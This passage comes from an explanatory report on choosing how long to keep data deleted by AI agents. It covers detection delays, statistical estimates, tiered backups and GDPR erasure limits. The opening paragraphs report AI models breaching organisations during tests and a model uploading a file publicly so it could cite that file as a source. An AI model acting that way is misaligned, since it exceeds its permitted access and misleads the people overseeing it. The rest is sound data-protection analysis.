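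Other developers have also reported incidents late. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that on 30 July Anthropic disclosed incidents dating back to April. The three to four months between the earliest incident and its disclosure can't be separated into the time Anthropic took to notice and the time it took to tell anyone. The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* says that Meta and Moonshot AI also reported such incidents months afterwards.

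An older incident may have gone unnoticed for longer. In September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* presented six reports of behaviour the company had observed in the previous six months. The Indian Express dates one of them to October 2025, when a model being tested uploaded a file to a public hosting service so that it could cite it as a source. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* describes a very similar upload that OpenAI discovered on 25 May 2026. If the two outlets are describing the same event, OpenAI took about seven months to discover it, but neither outlet links the two dates.

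The agent deletions described earlier were noticed much faster. Crane was asking for help within ten minutes of losing PocketOS's database, and Davidov's agent told him it had removed the wrong folder. These cases can't show that people usually notice agents' deletions quickly, because nobody can post about a deletion they haven't noticed.

### Splitting detection by channel

The owner can better estimate how long a mistake will go unnoticed by asking how each kind of mistake would be noticed, since each way of noticing has its own delay. A single guess such as "we'd probably notice within a month" mixes these delays together.

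An automatic alert can cut the time to detection to minutes or hours, as with Facebook's device records, but only for mistakes it is set up to detect. An alert that fires when an agent deletes more than 500 files won't fire when the agent deletes one small folder of tax records. The owner should therefore estimate what share of mistakes would trigger the alert and how long it would take somebody to read it, including any weekend.

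If someone reviews the agent's deletions every *T* days and mistakes are equally likely on any day, the next review comes *T*/2 days after a mistake on average, and *T* days at worst. With a 30-day undo period, a quarterly review would come in time for about a third of mistakes, because 30 days is about a third of a quarter. A weekly review would come in time for all of them, with at least four reviews before the period ends.

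The reviewer also has to recognise the mistake. If each check has a 70 percent chance of catching it and four checks fall within the undo period, the chance that all four miss it is 0.3⁴, or less than 1 percent. This assumes the checks are independent. A reviewer who doesn't know that "misc_2019" contains the tax records will probably pass over it every week, in which case four checks are no more likely to catch the mistake than one.

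An outside complaint takes more steps. Someone has to notice the loss, care enough to report it, and find out where to send the report, which then has to reach a person who understands it. The owner should estimate how long each step takes. Even Facebook, with its many users who might complain, needed 100 days. A firm with three clients may have to wait until one of them needs the missing document.

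Many deleted files have no alert, review or outside user to reveal the loss. Someone will notice only when they next need the file, so the owner can estimate the delay from how often people use the file.

### Files that people miss only when they need them

Suppose people open a file at irregular times, once every *m* days on average, and a recent use doesn't make another use any more or less likely. The chance that somebody opens it on a given day is about 1/*m*. The chance that nobody opens it for *W* days in a row is about (1 − 1/*m*) multiplied by itself *W* times, which is close to exp(−W/m), where exp is the exponential function. If each attempt to open the deleted file reveals the mistake, then

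share noticed within W days = 1 − exp(−W/m)

The table gives the results for three windows, along with the day by which people have noticed half of the mistakes.

| Average gap between uses | Noticed within 7 days | Noticed within 30 days | Noticed within 90 days | Half noticed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 21% | 63% | 95% | Day 21 |
| 91 days | 7% | 28% | 63% | Day 63 |
| 365 days | 2% | 8% | 22% | Day 253 |

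If people use a file about once a month at irregular times, more than a third of mistaken deletions would go unnoticed until after a 30-day trash period expires. This is because irregular uses come in clusters with long gaps between them, and a deletion can fall at the start of a long gap.

These figures don't account for the time needed to respond. To estimate coverage, the owner uses *W* − *R* instead of *W*. If restoring takes three days, the share for monthly files in a 30-day window falls from 63 to 59 percent.

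People don't always recognise a missing file as a mistake. If only half of the failed attempts to open a deleted file lead someone to recognise the deletion, the average time to notice the mistake doubles. For a file that people use every 30 days, that average rises from 30 days to 60, and the share of mistakes noticed within a 30-day undo window falls from 63 percent to 39 percent.

**When files are used on fixed dates, the estimate should come from a calendar instead of the formula.** If the firm opens its payroll file on the 25th of every month, someone will look for a deleted copy within 31 days. The tax records in the earlier example had no such date until the following January. People often ask for a clean-up just after finishing a job, when they may not need its files again for a long time. If an owner has the tax folder tidied the week after filing the return, the wait before anyone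 needs those files again is nearly as long as it can be.

To estimate *m*, the owner can count how often people opened a file over the past year. Four openings give an average gap of about 91 days. If nobody opened the file, the owner can't tell from the count whether the gap is one year or ten. The count excludes openings by backup software, virus scanners and the agent itself, because these wouldn't lead anyone to notice that the file was missing. If the service doesn't record openings, the owner can pick twenty folders and ask the people responsible for them when they next expect to need each one.

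The sample should resemble the files the agent is likely to delete by mistake. An agent looking for clutter will tend to choose files that nobody has opened recently, so an average across the whole drive would overstate how often those files are opened.

Averaging different kinds of files together causes another error. Suppose half of the mistaken deletions involve files that people use every 7 days and half involve files that they use once a year. The average gap is 186 days, and with that number the formula predicts that people will notice only 15 percent of the mistakes within 30 days. Calculated separately, the shares are 99 percent for the weekly files and 8 percent for the yearly ones, or 53 percent overall. The owner should report the groups separately, because even the correct total hides the fact that the window protects almost none of the yearly files.

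If a mistake could be noticed in several ways, it goes unnoticed only until the first of them happens. Suppose a review would catch 60 percent of mistakes within the undo period, and the next use of the affected item would catch 28 percent. If the two are independent, both miss 29 percent of mistakes (0.40 × 0.72), so together they catch 71 percent. But they may miss the same mistakes, since a reviewer may not recognise an obscure folder that nobody opens. In the worst case, next use catches only mistakes that the review also catches, and the total stays at 60 percent. An owner without evidence that the two are independent should plan with the lower number.

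### Why restore logs make detection look fast

A firm that has used a trash folder for years may have a log of every restoration, with the dates of deletion and recovery. This log can understate how long mistakes go unnoticed, because it omits those noticed only after the files were permanently deleted. Even if most restorations happen within two weeks, a 30-day window may be too short.

The log of a trash folder that keeps files for 30 days can't record a successful restoration after day 30. A person who looks for a file on day 45 finds nothing to restore, so the log gains no entry. The log contains only the mistakes that people noticed in time, and it can't show a delay longer than the window.

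The effect is strong enough to make very different situations look alike. Assume that people restore a file as soon as they miss it. The average delay in the log is then

m − W / (exp(W/m) − 1)

With a 30-day window, the average delay in the log would be 13 days for files that people use every 30 days on average, 14 days for files used every 91 days and 15 days for files used every 365 days. These averages are too close for an owner to tell the three groups apart. Yet the log would omit 37 of every 100 mistakes in the first group, 72 in the second and 92 in the third.

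The spread of dates in the log is a better clue than the average. In the monthly group, the last ten days of the window have about half as many restorations as the first ten. In the yearly group, they have 95 percent as many. If people are still restoring files steadily as the window closes, more of them are probably looking for files after it has closed.

Even a few late restorations can point to a large hidden loss. For yearly files, people notice about 2.6 percent of mistakes between day 20 and day 30. Two restorations in that period would suggest roughly 78 mistaken deletions, and people would notice about 72 of those only after the undo period ended. An estimate based on two events is very rough, but it shows why an owner shouldn't dismiss them as rare exceptions. Reminder emails can distort the pattern by prompting people to check the trash just before it empties, and some people restore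 files because they changed their minds, not to correct a mistake.

The published incidents have a related weakness, because they could not include a deletion that nobody noticed. Facebook's 21 cases are ones in which engineers used the temporary copies, and Google's 19 are recovery efforts. Google's remark that people report or detect most problems within 60 days can likewise include only the problems that came to light.

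### Collecting the missing cases

The easiest correction is to record failed requests as well as successful ones. When somebody looks for an item and finds that it has expired, the firm should note what the item was, when the person needed it and when the agent deleted it. The Railway customer who publicly asked for help after the 48 hours had run out was making such a request.

Most people who find that a deleted file is no longer in the trash won't fill in a form, so the firm has to ask about these cases. A help desk can add "expired before we could restore it" to its list of outcomes, and a manager can ask at the end of a quarter whether anyone has had to recreate a missing document. The firm usually has to get the deletion date from the audit log. If it keeps that log for only 30 days, the date will be gone by the time the first late request arrives.

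Failed requests still leave out mistakes that nobody has noticed yet. To find those, the firm can randomly sample the agent's deletions and ask each item's owner whether the agent should have deleted it. The sampled items must still be recoverable, so that the owner can open them instead of judging them by name.

Suppose an agent deletes 12,000 items in three months. The firm checks 300 at random and finds 6 mistakes, or 2 percent, which suggests about 240 mistakes in total. If the trash is the firm's only way to recover items and its log lists 60 wrongly deleted items that were restored, people noticed and restored about a quarter of the mistakes.

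With 6 mistakes in a sample of 300, the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from about 0.9 to 4.3 percent, or 110 to 515 mistakes. People would then have restored between 12 and 55 percent of them. A larger sample would narrow the range. Even if the firm found no mistakes in 300 checks, the true rate could still be about 1 percent, or 120 mistakes a quarter. If some folders matter much more than others, the firm should sample those separately, since a random 300 may not include any of them.

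An audit shows how many mistakes there are, but not how long people would have taken to notice them, because the auditor tells the owner straight away. The firm can estimate the delay without anyone losing data by tracking files that still exist. It picks files similar to those the agent deletes and records how long after a common start date somebody next opens each one.

Some of the files will still be unopened when the firm wants its answer, and leaving them out would repeat the error in the restore log. Survival analysis is a set of statistical methods for this situation. Medical researchers use it when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, so they know only that those patients survived at least that long. Here, a file "survives" until someone opens it.

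Suppose a firm follows ten files and people open two of them by day 10, leaving 80 percent unopened. The firm added three of the remaining eight to the study only 20 days ago, so it has no data on them after day 20. It can follow the other five to day 60, and people open one of them, on day 45, leaving 80 percent of those five unopened. Multiplying the two proportions gives 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64. An estimated 64 percent of the files would still be unopened after 60 days, so people would have noticed 36 percent of deletions by then.

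Statisticians call this the Kaplan–Meier estimate. Looking only at the three files that people opened would have suggested that people notice every deletion within 60 days. Dividing those three by all ten files would have given 30 percent, which wrongly treats the three newer files as though the firm had watched them for the full period.

The method works only if the files with short records are similar to the rest. If the firm added all of its tax folders last month, the older files can't stand in for them. The method also can't produce estimates beyond the longest record. After following files for 60 days, the firm has no data about day 300, and a folder that people open every January will look the same as one that nobody will ever need again. Asking the accountant about that folder is quicker and more accurate.

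## Choosing how long to keep deleted data

If someone reviews the agent's deletions on a schedule, an owner who can change the recovery window can base its length on that schedule. If the firm has records of how long past mistakes took to notice and repair, the owner can choose what share of mistakes the window should cover. An owner who can also put a price on a lost item can lengthen the window until one more day would cost as much as it saves.

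All three methods give a value for the effective window (*W*), so the number has to hold for the route the agent really uses.

### Building the window around a review

Suppose a system lists the agent's deletions every *T* days. Each list waits up to *Q* days before a reviewer has read it, and restoring a wrongly deleted item takes up to *R* days. The unluckiest mistake happens just after a list comes out, so it waits the full interval for the next one. The window covers even that mistake if

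W ≥ T + Q + R

With a weekly list, two days of queue and one day to restore, the owner needs a window of 10 days.

The queue and the restoration take three days, so with a seven-day window the firm can recover an item only if the next weekly list comes out within four days of the mistake. If mistakes are spread evenly over the week, that is true of 4/7 of them, or 57 percent. An eight-day window covers 71 percent, a nine-day window 86 percent and a ten-day window all of them. If the owner can't lengthen a seven-day window, producing the list every four days also covers all mistakes.

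These are calendar days. If the list comes out on a Friday and the reviewer needs two working days, the queue lasts until Tuesday, and the window has to be 12 days. If the reviewer might miss a week for a holiday, the window has to be 17 days, even if no weekend falls within the two working days.

The rule also assumes that the reviewer recognises every mistake on the first review. If each review has a 70 percent chance of catching a given mistake, the 10-day window allows one review, which catches 70 percent of mistakes. A 17-day window allows two reviews, which together catch 91 percent, and a 24-day window allows three, which catch 97 percent. These figures hold only if the reviews are independent and every list repeats the items that are still recoverable.

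This method suits a new agent because it needs no history of past mistakes. It doesn't help with a folder that the reviewer will never recognise as important.

### Covering a chosen share of mistakes

To set a coverage target, the owner needs to know the distribution of D + R, or what share of mistakes are noticed and repaired within a day, within a week, and so on. This example uses an invented distribution in which half of mistakes take 3 days or less and 90 percent take 30 days or less.

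The delays before mistakes are noticed follow a lognormal distribution, which means they form a bell curve when plotted on a scale where each step multiplies the delay by ten (1 day, 10 days, 100 days). On an ordinary scale, most delays bunch at the short end and a few stretch for months. One mistake in ten takes more than ten times the median delay to be noticed and, because the curve is symmetrical, one in ten takes less than a tenth of the median, or about seven hours.

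| Recovery window | Mistakes covered |
|---|---|
| 2 days | 41% |
| 7 days | 68% |
| 30 days | 90% |
| 60 days | 95% |
| 90 days | 97% |

Keeping deleted data for 30 days instead of 2 raises the share of mistakes noticed in time by 49 percentage points. Keeping it for another 60 days adds only 7 more. Noticing 90 percent of mistakes in time requires keeping the data for 30 days, 95 percent requires about 58, and 99 percent requires about 196.

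It helps to start with the number of permanent losses the firm could accept, which is easier to judge than a coverage percentage alone. If an agent makes 12 mistaken deletions a year, a window that covers 95 percent of them leaves 0.6 a year unrecoverable, or one about every 20 months. If the firm would accept one every five years, or 0.2 a year, the window must cover 98.3 percent of mistakes, which takes about 137 days.

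The length of the window depends heavily on the mistakes that take longest to notice, and an owner has the least data on those. In a record of 20 past mistakes, only two lie beyond the 90th percentile. If the true 90th percentile were 20 days, a 95 percent target would need a 34-day window, but if it were 45 days, the target would need a 97-day window. With so few cases, an owner should treat the result as a range and use the upper end where storage is cheap. The record also needs sources other than the restore log, which omits every mistake noticed after the window closed.

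Because coverage counts every mistake equally, a coverage target works best when the items are worth roughly the same.

### Balancing storage against losses

Keeping deleted data costs money, and Bennett (2018), in *Tradeoffs in Resiliency*, a talk based on five years of data integrity work at Google, describes trade-offs between risk and cost as inevitable in deciding what to protect. For a recovery window, the owner can calculate where the balance lies. Each extra day of retention has a price, and each one rescues some mistakes that would otherwise be permanent. The owner lengthens the window until the two are equal:

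h = λ · L · f(W)

- *h* is what it costs per year to make the window one day longer.
- *λ* (lambda) is the number of mistaken deletions per year.
- *L* is the average loss when the firm can't recover an item, in practice what it costs to recreate the item or manage without it.
- *f(W)* is the share of mistakes for which D + R falls on the day that the extension would add.

If the undo window is a day longer, the trash always holds one more day of deletions. If storage costs two cents per gigabyte a month and the agent deletes about 208 gigabytes a day, the extra day costs about $50 a year. Deleting 208 gigabytes a day is a lot for an office agent, but plausible for one that creates and discards large temporary files.

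This example assumes 12 mistakes a year, a loss of $5,000 for each and the same invented distribution. Without any recovery, losses would be $60,000 a year. About 0.33 percent of mistakes have a D + R of around 30 days, so keeping data one more day at that point prevents about $195 of losses a year and costs $50. By day 90, an extra day prevents only about $25. The losses prevented by an extra day equal its cost at about 63 days.

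| Recovery window | Storage per year | Expected losses per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | $350 | $19,100 | $19,450 |
| 30 days | $1,500 | $6,000 | $7,500 |
| 63 days | $3,150 | $2,700 | $5,850 |
| 90 days | $4,500 | $1,750 | $6,250 |
| 180 days | $9,000 | $700 | $9,700 |

Any window from 45 to 90 days keeps the total within 7 percent of its 63-day minimum, so the owner doesn't need to find the exact number. A seven-day window more than triples the total compared with 63 days.

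All of these inputs are invented, so what matters is how the answer moves when they change.

| Change to the example | Best window | Mistakes covered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63 days | 95% |
| Each loss costs $500 | 17 days | 83% |
| Each loss costs $50,000 | 188 days | 99% |
| 90th percentile is 10 days | 29 days | 99% |
| 90th percentile is 90 days | 83 days | 89% |
| 90th percentile is 3 years | 81 days | 76% |

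Multiplying the loss by ten roughly triples the window. In the last row, the window is slightly shorter even though mistakes take much longer to notice. The mistakes noticed late are spread so thinly over several years that each extra day of storage would recover few of them. Adding days therefore stops being worth the expense while a quarter of mistakes are still unrecoverable, and those mistakes cost about $14,000 a year. An owner with that result would do better to spend money on finding mistakes sooner than on storage.

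The equation can also give too short a window. Suppose ten of the 12 mistakes come to light within 60 days, and the other two involve annual records that nobody will need for 10 to 12 months. Keeping data for a 61st or 62nd day would rescue nothing more, so an owner who extends the window one day at a time will stop at 60. Extending it to 370 days would cost another $15,500 a year and rescue both sets of records, which is worth doing if each loss costs more than $7,750. When the delays fall into clusters like this, the owner should compare the total cost of several windows.

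Using a single average for *L* causes a related error. In the equation, *L* is the loss from mistakes that people notice around day *W*, which may be larger than the loss from other mistakes. If the late discoveries are mostly tax and legal records and the early ones are mostly drafts, using the overall average makes the window too short.

### Sixty days or the maximum allowed

Engineers at Google and Facebook have published conflicting advice on how long to keep deleted data. Google's engineers list 15, 30, 45 and 60 days as common periods for soft deletion. In their experience, people report or detect most account hijackings and data integrity problems within 60 days, so the case for keeping soft-deleted data longer "may not be strong". Cohn-Gordon and colleagues, who built Facebook's deletion system, argue that a company should keep recovery copies for as long as its deletion policy permits,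 which was 90 days at Facebook.

Google's statement gives less support to a 60-day limit than it first appears to. "The majority" could mean 55 percent or 95 percent of the problems that came to light. The statement also combines data problems with hijacked accounts. People often discover a hijacked account when they next try to log in, but a file deleted by an agent doesn't lock anyone out, so it may go unnoticed for longer. Google's engineers also treat soft deletion as one of several layers of protection, with backups behind it. A small firm that copies the 60-day limit but has no backups takes a bigger risk than Google does.

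Even if most mistakes are noticed early, most of the damage may come from those noticed late. In Google's study, the hardest recoveries followed late discoveries.

In the invented example, keeping deleted data for 90 days instead of 60 costs another $1,500 a year and covers another 1.9 percent of mistakes, or one more recovery about every four and a half years. The extra month is worth paying for if the average loss exceeds about $6,700. Google's engineers are therefore right if losses average $5,000, and Facebook's are right if they average $50,000.

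For a small firm's office agent, storage may be cheap enough to clearly justify the longer period. If the agent deletes 2 gigabytes a day instead of 208, the extra month costs about $15 a year and breaks even if losing the data would cost the firm about $67. The balance equation would then suggest keeping deleted data for more than a year. That figure depends on the far end of an invented curve, but it does show that storage costs are no reason for such a firm to keep the window at 30 days.

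The case for a longer window is stronger when an error deletes data gradually, because each extra day makes another day's deletions recoverable, even if the window doesn't reach back to the start. If Facebook's 100-day video bug deleted videos at a steady rate, 40 percent of them would have been unrecoverable at discovery with a 60-day window, compared with 10 percent with a 90-day window. Hundreds of millions of videos were deleted, so the difference would be tens of millions of videos.

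But keeping copies for the maximum period doesn't guarantee recovery. For Facebook's two-year bug, on the same assumption, extending the window from 60 days to 90 only reduces the loss from 92 percent to 88. Facebook's copies also expire piece by piece, each 90 days after the system made it. Deleting an account with many years of posts can take more than 90 days, and then the first copies expire before the deletion finishes, so nobody can restore the whole account.

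Cohn-Gordon and colleagues report too few detection times to show how many of Facebook's recoveries would have failed with a 60-day limit.

Facebook's rule is the safer starting point for an owner who knows little about how long mistakes go unnoticed, because it doesn't require estimating the delay or the loss. The owner can later shorten the window for large, low-value data. Privacy rules may require a shorter window for personal data. If serious mistakes are noticed only after a year, neither 60 nor 90 days is enough, and the owner needs a different kind of copy for the affected items.

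### Why one window for everything works badly

Most plans for recovering data already include two numbers. The recovery point objective is how much recent work an organisation is prepared to lose, measured in time, and the recovery time objective is how long a restoration may take. *Define RPO and RTO*, a lesson on planning backups, recommends setting both separately for each dataset. It counts finding the credentials and checking the result as part of the recovery time. The University of Cambridge's *Recovery Objectives (RTO and RPO)* likewise lists the objectives the university has agreed for each of its services.

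The recovery window, which is how long deleted data is kept, is a third number that the first two don't determine. A service could copy its database every hour, restore it in ten minutes and overwrite each copy the next day. It would meet demanding targets for the first two numbers but couldn't recover a table that someone deleted last week. The reasons for setting the recovery window separately for each dataset are at least as strong as they are for the other two numbers.

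Consider a firm whose agent works with three kinds of data. Again, the figures are invented.

| Data | Mistakes per year | Loss from each | Average gap between uses | Cost per year of one more day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary exports | 8 | $200 | 7 days | $40 |
| Client documents | 3 | $5,000 | 30 days | $8 |
| Annual records | 1 | $40,000 | 365 days | $2 |

The exports are bulky and worth little, while the annual records take up almost no space. We assume that people notice a deletion when they next need the item, as in the next-use formula, and can restore it at once. Instead of keeping everything for 60 days, the firm could spend almost the same money to keep exports for 14 days, client documents for 120 days and annual records for two years.

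| Result | 60 days for everything | Separate windows |
|---|---|---|
| Exports covered | Nearly 100% | 86% |
| Client documents covered | 86% | 98% |
| Annual records covered | 15% | 86% |
| All mistakes covered | 89.5% | 89.4% |
| Storage per year | $3,000 | $2,980 |
| Expected losses per year | $36,000 | $5,900 |

The two plans cover the same share of mistakes, but separate windows cut expected losses by about five-sixths compared with the single window. Most of the money spent on the single window goes to keeping deleted exports long after anyone would have noticed they were missing.

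The owner can sort real data by how long people might go without opening an item and how much harm its loss would cause. Something that people use daily and can easily recreate needs only a short undo window. If people use an item rarely but couldn't replace it, the window should run past its next expected use. A contract that people would read only in a dispute has no predictable next use, so it needs an archive copy that the agent can't delete.

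Three or four groups are usually enough, since more would be hard to maintain. Unsorted items should go into a group with a long window, because keeping a few unneeded files does less harm than losing a contract that someone forgot to label.

The groups can also fail when files move between them, a problem that particularly affects agents. Many storage services set the window for each container rather than each file. If an agent moves a tax folder into a "temporary" area and deletes it there a week later, the folder gets the temporary area's short window. The owner can guard against this by denying the agent permission to move items out of the long-window containers, or by counting such moves as deletions when listing the agent's commands.

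### Copies that thin out with age

A two-year window isn't available in every product, and keeping every version for two years may cost too much. Tiered retention is a cheaper way to reach back that far. The system makes frequent copies, discards most of them soon, and keeps a few widely spaced ones for much longer.

Google's engineers describe a scheme in which a service takes quick local snapshots several hours apart and keeps them for a few days. It also makes cheaper copies every two days and keeps those for longer. Datazone, a company that sells backup services, recommends a scheme called grandfather-father-son, which keeps daily copies for seven days, weekly copies for four to five weeks and monthly copies for twelve months.

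| Copies | Time left after a mistake, at worst | Recent work missing, at worst |
|---|---|---|
| 7 daily | 6 days | 1 day |
| 5 weekly | 4 weeks | 1 week |
| 12 monthly | 11 months | 1 month |

At most 24 copies cover about a year, which would take 365 copies if they were all daily. The time left to undo a mistake is one interval shorter than the full period because the mistake can happen just before the next copy.

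Datazone considers 30 days the minimum for a small business, because gradual data corruption often goes unnoticed for two or three weeks. It gives no data for that estimate and has an interest in selling longer retention, but the delays at Google and Facebook suggest the estimate may be too short.

Monthly copies kept for twelve months would have been enough for the small firm whose agent deleted the tax folder on 5 March. The 1 March copy would still have existed on 10 January, when the owner looked for the folder. It would have lacked only the changes made in the four days before the deletion.

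The number of copies at the top level affects how long people have to find damage. akkartik.name (2011), a personal site, describes a daily and a weekly copy as the simplest such scheme, and as giving you a week to detect damage. The site is correct that people have to find the damage before it reaches the oldest copy. But if there is only one weekly copy and each new one overwrites it, a mistake on the evening before the weekly run leaves less than a day to find it, so guaranteeing a week requires two weekly copies.

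Sparse copies also miss anything that was created and deleted between them. A file that existed for 10 days has about a one in three chance of appearing in a monthly copy. Google Music had this problem when it tried to recover the roughly 600,000 tracks its deletion program had wrongly removed. Backup tapes held 436,223 of them. The program had removed the other 161,000 or so before any backup ran. Most of those were shop-bought or promotional tracks, which Google could replace from the store's copies, but for some it had to request new uploads from users' devices.

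Old copies are also often slower to use. Google had to recall more than 5,000 tapes by truck, and restoring the tracks on them took almost a week. The owner should measure the response time separately for each tier. If the older copies consist of one full backup and a long series of daily changes, the system has to restore the full backup and then replay every change in order. After three years that means more than 1,000 backups, any of which could fail, so the system needs to make a new full copy from time to time.

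How useful an old copy is depends on what people want from it. An editorial on SQLServerCentral, a site for database administrators, describes systems that would have struggled to go back even a week because too many later transactions would have been missing. Such gaps are a reason not to replace a whole live database with an old copy, but a single item can stay useful for years. An administrator commenting on SQLServerCentral (2018) keeps the last three days of backups within easy reach, older ones on tape and a separate copy from the end of each year. One client was certain that he had submitted an application in 2012 that had since vanished from the database. The 2012 copy contained other applications from him but not that one, which settled the question.

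Restoring a single item may still cause a conflict. Cohn-Gordon and colleagues give the example of a deleted user account whose phone number now belongs to somebody else, which Facebook's system does not restore. Such conflicts build up over time, so a copy from last year is more dependable for a finished document than for a live customer record.

Repairing a gradual error may require several backup copies. If an agent damages a few invoices every night for three months, the latest monthly copy will have intact versions of the invoices it damaged this week, but not of those it damaged in the first month. The firm has to take each invoice from the last copy made before the agent damaged it, then merge the results with the current records.

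The owner can also make copies at chosen moments instead of on a schedule. In *Backups aren't enough*, Johnny (2026) describes accidentally deleting his entire Documents folder. Months later, his backups only just saved some of the data from permanent loss. He now recommends making "restore points", which are copies that someone deliberately keeps.

A good time to make a backup copy is just before an agent's clean-up job, because the owner knows when the job will start. The copy then includes everything the agent is about to touch, even a file created that morning. If the firm runs a clean-up every quarter and keeps each copy for 13 months, it never holds more than five copies. A file used once a year will be needed again within 12 months, which leaves about a month to notice the loss and restore the file before the copy expires. The copy has to be stored where the agent's credentials don't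 give it access.

### Signs of a badly chosen window

Some of these signs are visible before anyone loses data.

- **The window is no longer than the review interval.** A 30-day trash with a monthly review has no room for the queue or the restoration.
- **It can open and close while the office is shut.** An office that closes for ten days at the end of December can lose everything its agent deletes on the first evening if the window is seven days.
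- **The only reason for the number is that it was the default.** Thirty days may turn out to be right, but the provider chose it without knowing which files the firm opens once a year.
- **The agent's job has changed and the window hasn't.** A week may have been plenty when the agent cleared temporary exports. It won't be enough once the agent starts tidying contracts.
- **People are still restoring items at a steady rate when the window closes**, or they ask for items that have already expired.
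- **Somebody shortened the window to reduce a storage bill without checking which data caused it.** Usually a few bulky folders are responsible, and the owner could have shortened the window for those alone.
- **People store things in the trash on purpose.** They have learned that it keeps items for a long time, and a routine purge will eventually destroy something they meant to keep.

A window can also be longer than it needs to be. The owner can consider shortening it if nobody restores older items, nobody asks for expired ones, and random checks of the agent's old deletions find no mistakes. Any one of these signs could be misleading alone. For example, people may not restore older files simply because they don't know they still can.

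## What limits a longer window

A small firm can often store deleted data for a year at almost no cost, but the law may forbid it. Much of what an agent deletes is information about other people, some of whom have asked the firm to delete it. Storage also becomes expensive when data changes quickly. The longer a mistake stands, the more work colleagues do on top of it, so restoring the old version may overwrite newer work.

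### The right to erasure

Article 17 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) says that when a person has the right to erasure, "the controller shall have the obligation to erase personal data without undue delay". The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. Any one of six grounds is enough:

- The organisation no longer needs the data for the purpose it collected it for.
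- The person withdraws their consent, and the organisation has no other legal ground for using the data.
- The person objects to the use, and the organisation has no overriding reason to continue. For direct marketing, the objection alone is enough.
- The organisation used the data unlawfully.
- Another law requires the organisation to erase it.
- An online service collected the data from a child on the basis of consent.

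The organisation can keep whatever it needs for freedom of expression, a legal duty or public task, public health, archiving and research, or legal claims. If tax law requires a firm to keep its invoices, a customer can't make the firm erase them.

Article 17 requires erasure "without undue delay" but gives no number of days, and regulators have not settled one for backups. In 2025, 32 of the privacy regulators coordinated by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) examined erasure and received answers from 764 organisations. Half of the responding regulators raised concerns about backups, according to the EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026). Many organisations had no procedure for erasure requests and waited for new backups to overwrite old ones. The board accepts that editing a backup is not always advisable, since backups protect people's data against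 events such as ransomware. But an organisation that leaves its backups alone should keep track of erasure requests and apply them again to any system it restores. The board may still issue guidance on what "without undue delay" means for backups.

Under the Regulation's separate principle of storage limitation, an organisation may keep personal data only for as long as its purpose requires, even if nobody has made a request. Regulators criticised one organisation for taking the longest retention period for any of its activities and applying it to all of them. An owner does much the same by keeping every deleted customer record for 90 days because one folder of contracts needs that long.

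Most of what a recovery window retains is data that the firm meant to delete. In the earlier example, an agent deleted 12,000 items in three months, and about 240 of those deletions were mistakes. The other 11,760 or so items were in the trash only because nobody could yet tell them apart from the mistakes. The owner should be able to explain why keeping them is proportionate, and should take legal advice on the maximum window for personal data.

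### How long Google Cloud keeps deleted data

Google Cloud's timeline for deleting customers' data, last updated in May 2024, shows how long data can still exist after it can no longer be restored.

| Stage | What happens | Published time |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion request | The customer deletes a file, a project or an account | Day 0 |
| Soft deletion | Google marks the data for deletion, and some services keep it recoverable | Marking usually takes under 24 hours; recovery lasts up to 30 days |
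| Deletion from active systems | Google overwrites the data or destroys its encryption key | About two months after the request |
| Expiry from backups | Google retires the backups that still contain the data | Within six months of the request |

The commitment for the whole process is about 180 days. Individual products can set their own recovery period within that limit, and Google's file storage lets customers choose a period of up to 90 days.

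An owner planning for mistakes should rely only on the product's own recovery period. Google keeps its backups for disasters such as the loss of a data centre, so listing their 180 days as a recovery window would be a serious error. The 180 days do matter for privacy. A firm that tells a customer on day 31 that no copy remains may be wrong, because a backup copy could exist for another five months.

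Destroying the encryption key, known as cryptographic erasure, can avoid the wait for backups to expire. If Google encrypts a file and destroys the only key, nobody can read any copy of the file, including those in backups that won't expire for months.

### One delete command with two meanings

A longer undo period delays the erasures that customers ask for. Suppose a customer asks a firm to erase her record, and an AI agent deletes it after checking the request. The next day, the agent mistakes another customer's record for a duplicate and deletes that too. The storage system receives the same command both times. If the firm purges deleted records within a day, the second customer's history is gone before anyone notices the mistake. Keeping deleted records for 90 days would give the firm more time to recover it, but the firm would also hold the first customer's data for three months after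 she asked for its erasure.

The firm can treat the two deletions differently only if it records who asked for each one and why. A useful entry lists the person or process that started the deletion, the reason, the reference number of any request, and the items the request covered. The firm can then set the length of the undo window based on the reason.

| Recorded reason | Suitable window |
|---|---|
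| A person asked for erasure and staff confirmed the request | Very short, with no everyday access for staff |
| The firm's own period for keeping the data has ended | Short |
| An employee named the item to delete | The standard window |
| The agent chose the item during a clean-up | The longest permitted window |

The agent shouldn't be the only source of the reason for a deletion, because it may misread an email that says "take me off your list" as a request to erase an account. The deletion service can accept "erasure request" as a reason only with a reference number from a register that the agent can't edit. A deletion without a number gets the clean-up window. Since a genuine request leaves little time to correct a mistake, staff also need to check before the deletion that the agent has found the right Maria Lopez.

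While the firm checks a doubtful request, it can keep the data but stop using it, which the Regulation calls restriction of processing. The EDPB suggests this when an organisation needs time to decide. The board also describes an organisation whose software gathers a person's data from every system when the retention period ends, moves it out of employees' reach and erases it a month later. The report calls this an "interesting solution". This suggests that regulators care about who can reach the data during the wait as well as how long it lasts, though it is not a ruling that a month is always lawful.

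Some products don't let the firm shorten the window for a file that has already been deleted. Google Cloud's *Soft delete*, the documentation for its file storage, states that a soft-deleted file can't be permanently deleted until its period ends. Turning the feature off doesn't remove the file sooner, according to Google Cloud's *Disable soft delete*. If the firm chose 90 days to guard against its agent's mistakes, a customer's erased file will remain for 90 days too. An administrator could set the period to zero just before carrying out an erasure request and raise it again afterwards. But the change may not take effect for 30 seconds, and anything the agent deletes from the same bucket while the period is zero has no recovery window.

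A cleaner method is to encrypt each customer's records with a separate key. The firm can then carry out an erasure request by destroying one key, and everyone else's deleted files remain recoverable. But an agent with permission to destroy keys can make every copy of a customer's data unreadable at once, so key destruction belongs near the top of the owner's list of dangerous commands.

Recording the reason for each deletion also helps when the firm restores a backup. Suppose the firm restores last week's copy to undo an agent's bad clean-up. That copy still contains the records of customers whom the firm erased on request during the week. Before anyone uses the restored system, staff have to repeat those erasures without repeating the agent's mistaken ones, and a bare list of deleted records wouldn't show which were which.

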